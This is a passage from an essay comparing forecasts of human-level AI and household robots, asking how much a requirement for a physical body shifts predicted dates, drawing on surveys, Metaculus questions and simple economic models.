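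Kurzweil's date is earlier than Brooks's, but their wording doesn't support the explanation that Brooks required a body and Kurzweil didn't. Taken literally, Kurzweil's standard includes clearing tables and tidying bedrooms, because people were better than machines at both in 2017. He therefore did not get his early date by leaving out physical skill. Brooks clearly added consciousness as a condition, but a computer with no body could satisfy his phrase "computers/robots".

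Brooks also thought that machines as intelligent and conscious as dogs might take 50 to 100 years. Computers were already far better than dogs at chess and arithmetic, so he can't have been ranking them by how many mental tasks they could do. His forecast is therefore weak evidence about when machines will do human work, whether physical or not.

Hanson's answer is further evidence that a forecast can be late without a robot requirement. He gave the longest range in the table but said nothing about bodies, and he expected such computers to displace people in almost all job tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, answered "Soon", citing the falling price of computing. He expected cheap devices to have the raw computing power of a brain, the kind of milestone Moravec had forecast for the 2020s. Although both men were asked the same question, Schmidhuber was thinking about hardware and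 Hanson about a machine that does people's jobs.

Potter, a neuroengineer at Georgia Tech, did have a body in mind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015), he discussed how long it would take to duplicate human intelligence, and he thought the brain was much more complex than Kurzweil believed. His butler would need skilled hands. It would also need a face, a voice and skin good enough to fool its employer, much as in Harnad's Total Turing Test, though it could serve tea without them.

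In November 2025, a similar question on Metaculus, *When will a humanoid robot be created* (2023), had a median forecast of August 2056 for a robot that the public judges to be indistinguishable from a human. That is about sixty years earlier than Potter's shortest estimate, though only 66 forecasters had answered, and they had seen ten more years of progress. It is also 24 years later than the date Metaculus forecasters were giving for a household robot at about the same time. Both robots need a body, so if these small groups are any guide, the forecast date depends heavily on how human that body has to be.

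When Kruel asked Nilsson about human-level AI, Nilsson said the question should be split up, because machines were already better than people at chess, calculus and many planning tasks. His earlier "employment test" avoided the word "intelligence" and measured the share of human jobs that machines could also do. He set the threshold at 80 per cent of jobs, and gave a 10 per cent chance of machines reaching it by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100.

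The employment test almost certainly requires a body, although it doesn't mention one. A machine that works only through a computer could pass only if no more than a fifth of jobs needed someone to be physically present, and cooks, cleaners, nurses, builders, drivers and shop workers together make up far more than that. Robots would not have to do every physical job, because the remaining 20 per cent could include those that need the most manual dexterity. The test is therefore easier to pass than a definition that requires machines to do every job.

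### What roboticists expect

Levine gave his five-year estimate reluctantly. He preferred to predict when robots would be useful enough for people to buy, because they could then learn from experience on the job, and he hoped this would happen within one or two years. Patel kept narrowing the range until Levine agreed that five years was "a good median" for a robot that runs a house. Levine described an owner who asks for dinner at six, laundry on Saturdays and a weekly talk about the shopping, and then leaves the robot to work on its own for six months or a year.

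Patel inferred that such a robot could do most manual work in the economy by 2030. Levine did not accept this, and declined to estimate what share of physical labour robots would be able to do. He expected them to start with a narrow job, such as making coffee, and to take on more as they improved, with people supervising and correcting them. So a forecast that the household robot will arrive soon doesn't imply that robots will reach Nilsson's 80 per cent equally soon.

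Patel also raised the example of self-driving cars. Google started its project in 2009 and soon had impressive demonstrations, but the cars took well over a decade to reach wide use. If household robots followed the same path, a convincing demonstration in 2030 might not lead to ordinary use until the 2040s. Levine replied that programs now understand what they see much better than they did in 2009, and that a robot can make a mistake with the dishes, correct it and learn from it, whereas a mistake on the road may kill someone. The lower risk is a fair reason to expect faster learning with dishes, but it applies less well to caring for a baby or carrying boiling water, which a household robot might also have to do.

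Brooks and Goldberg were more cautious in 2025. Both thought useful humanoids were more than ten years away, but Levine's household robot could have wheels and grippers.

The roboticists' forecasts for machines that all need bodies differ by at least five years, more than the gap between the forecasts on the two Metaculus questions in October 2026.

### A gap of 69 years with the same bodies

The largest survey of AI researchers found a much bigger gap without changing the physical requirement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be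 able to do the same for every occupation, and the date for an even chance was 2116.

The task and occupation milestones both include plumbing and surgery, and both concern what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it. Yet researchers forecast the occupation milestone 69 years later than the task milestone. The gap was also more than sixty years in two earlier surveys, from 2016 and 2022.

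Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that it may be an effect of wording. They also point to two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably led people to give a later date for automating all occupations.

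The survey also tested the effect of wording. Grace and colleagues asked a randomly chosen half of the researchers how many years it would take to reach a given probability, such as 50 per cent. They gave the other half a number of years and asked for the probability. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers put an even chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Because the groups were random, this 17-year difference must come almost entirely from how the question was asked. It is more than five times the gap between the two Metaculus questions.

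Such large effects make it risky to compare a robot forecast from one survey with a no-robot forecast from another. They don't show that bodies are unimportant to the date, because all the researchers were already including physical tasks. The survey didn't measure how much earlier their dates would have been without those tasks.

The forecasters gave machines at least an even chance of being able to do each of 33 of the 39 listed tasks within ten years, including folding laundry. The tasks they expected to take longer included wiring a house and solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. Since mathematics requires no manual work, leaving out manual tasks might not have made their forecast dates much earlier.

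### A late date with no robot

Forecasts can be late even without a robot requirement, which suggests that the requirement is not the main cause of late dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, when they expected AI that can do non-physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. In June, forecasters on Metaculus expected a general AI system by 2033, even though the definition they used includes a robot requirement.

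The panel's definition does not require a robot but is very strict in other ways. The AI must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. A system that outdid top lawyers, programmers and accountants but not top music teachers would fail. The general system on Metaculus has to pass only four tests, and can pass the robotic one by building a single car.

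The panel also had to estimate when more than half of its members would agree that such AI existed. People can disagree for years about whether a machine has met a complicated standard, so that date could fall well after the machine is built.

The 2050 figure is also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. An overall chance of 50 per cent therefore requires a conditional chance of 62.5 per cent (50 ÷ 80). The experts' conditional forecast reached 50 per cent in 2050 and 75 per cent in 2065, so it would reach 62.5 per cent in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different answers, but it puts the experts' date even later than 2050.

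Forecast dates also depend on who is asked, even for the same computer work. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

Recent experience suggests that many forecasters expect AI progress to be slower than it is. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In the institute's own survey, for example, the panel expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage software tasks of between three and four hours at 80 per cent reliability.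 A model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

Correcting for this should move the panel's date for non-physical work earlier, but robot forecasts should not move by the same amount. Moravec expected robots as capable as lizards by 2010, and in late 2026 robots still can't do ordinary housework reliably in an unfamiliar home. If forecasters have been predicting software progress too late and robot progress too early, requiring a body adds a longer delay than their dates imply.

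The evidence supports only a loose estimate of how much a robot requirement changes forecast dates. The Metaculus gap has varied between about three and six years, and the robot probably accounts for a good part of it. Changing the wording moved researchers' dates by 17 years. Forecasts that require top performance in every profession at a limited cost give mid-century dates, even without a robot. Anyone comparing two forecasts should therefore check how strict each standard is and who answered before attributing the difference to embodiment.

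### Forecasts of growth, jobs and research

The date that matters depends on the forecast's purpose. A country's output includes houses, meals and medical care as well as software, so a forecast of economic growth has to account for physical work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compares the views of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the American public. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. For a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of around 4 per cent. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or some 10 million lost jobs.

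That scenario combines cognitive and physical progress, so it can't show how much the robots contribute. A simple model can separate the two kinds of progress. Let C be the amount of cognitive work an economy does and P the amount of physical work, both set to 1 today. If the two kinds of work are hard to substitute for each other, output might be Y = 2 ÷ (1/C + 1/P), which also equals 1 today.

| Cognitive work (C) | Physical work (P) | Output (Y) |
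|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

With ten times as much cognitive work and no robots, output rises by about 80 per cent. Even unlimited cognitive work can only double output, because production also needs physical work. If robots also multiply physical work by ten, output rises tenfold. If enough office workers took up manual work to double the amount of physical work, the limit without robots would rise to four times today's output.

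The ceiling depends on the assumption that thinking is a poor substitute for physical work. Better planning can save much of that work, for example by designing a house that needs fewer bricks. In a version of the model where the two substitute easily, Y = ((√C + √P) ÷ 2)², ten times as much cognitive work raises output from 1 to 4.3, and output has no upper limit. An economist who expects explosive growth without robots has to believe something like this second version. An economist who uses the first version must estimate when robots will arrive before forecasting that output will more than double.

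Employment forecasts also depend on the robot date, for a similar reason. If AI takes over office work but robots remain clumsy, roofers and nurses keep their jobs, and people who lose office jobs can move into physical work. Metaculus forecasters expect a much bigger change than the economists' rapid scenario implies. Five years after AGI, they expect 39.7 per cent of the American population covered by employment statistics to have a job, compared with around 60 per cent now, and the world economy to grow by 7.4 per cent a year. Only 28 people had answered the employment question and 35 the growth question, so these figures deserve much less weight than the dates for AGI.

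Research is different because much of it happens on computers. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and an AI researcher mainly writes programs, runs them on remote machines and studies the results. A forecast of when AI will automate that work can leave robots out, at least until progress depends on building chip factories and power stations faster than people can build them. In biology and chemistry, someone has to handle the samples, but technicians can carry out experiments that an AI has designed, as long as there are enough technicians to keep up with it.

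Metaculus forecasts fit this distinction. In October 2026, forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after the first weakly general system, which doesn't have to control a robot. The median date for the weakly general system was September 2027, so superintelligence would arrive in January 2030, ten months before the median date for a general system that can build a model Ferrari. Adding medians is only approximate, and different people answered the three questions. But the forecasts leave open the possibility that an AI could become far better than people at research before any AI passes the model-car test.
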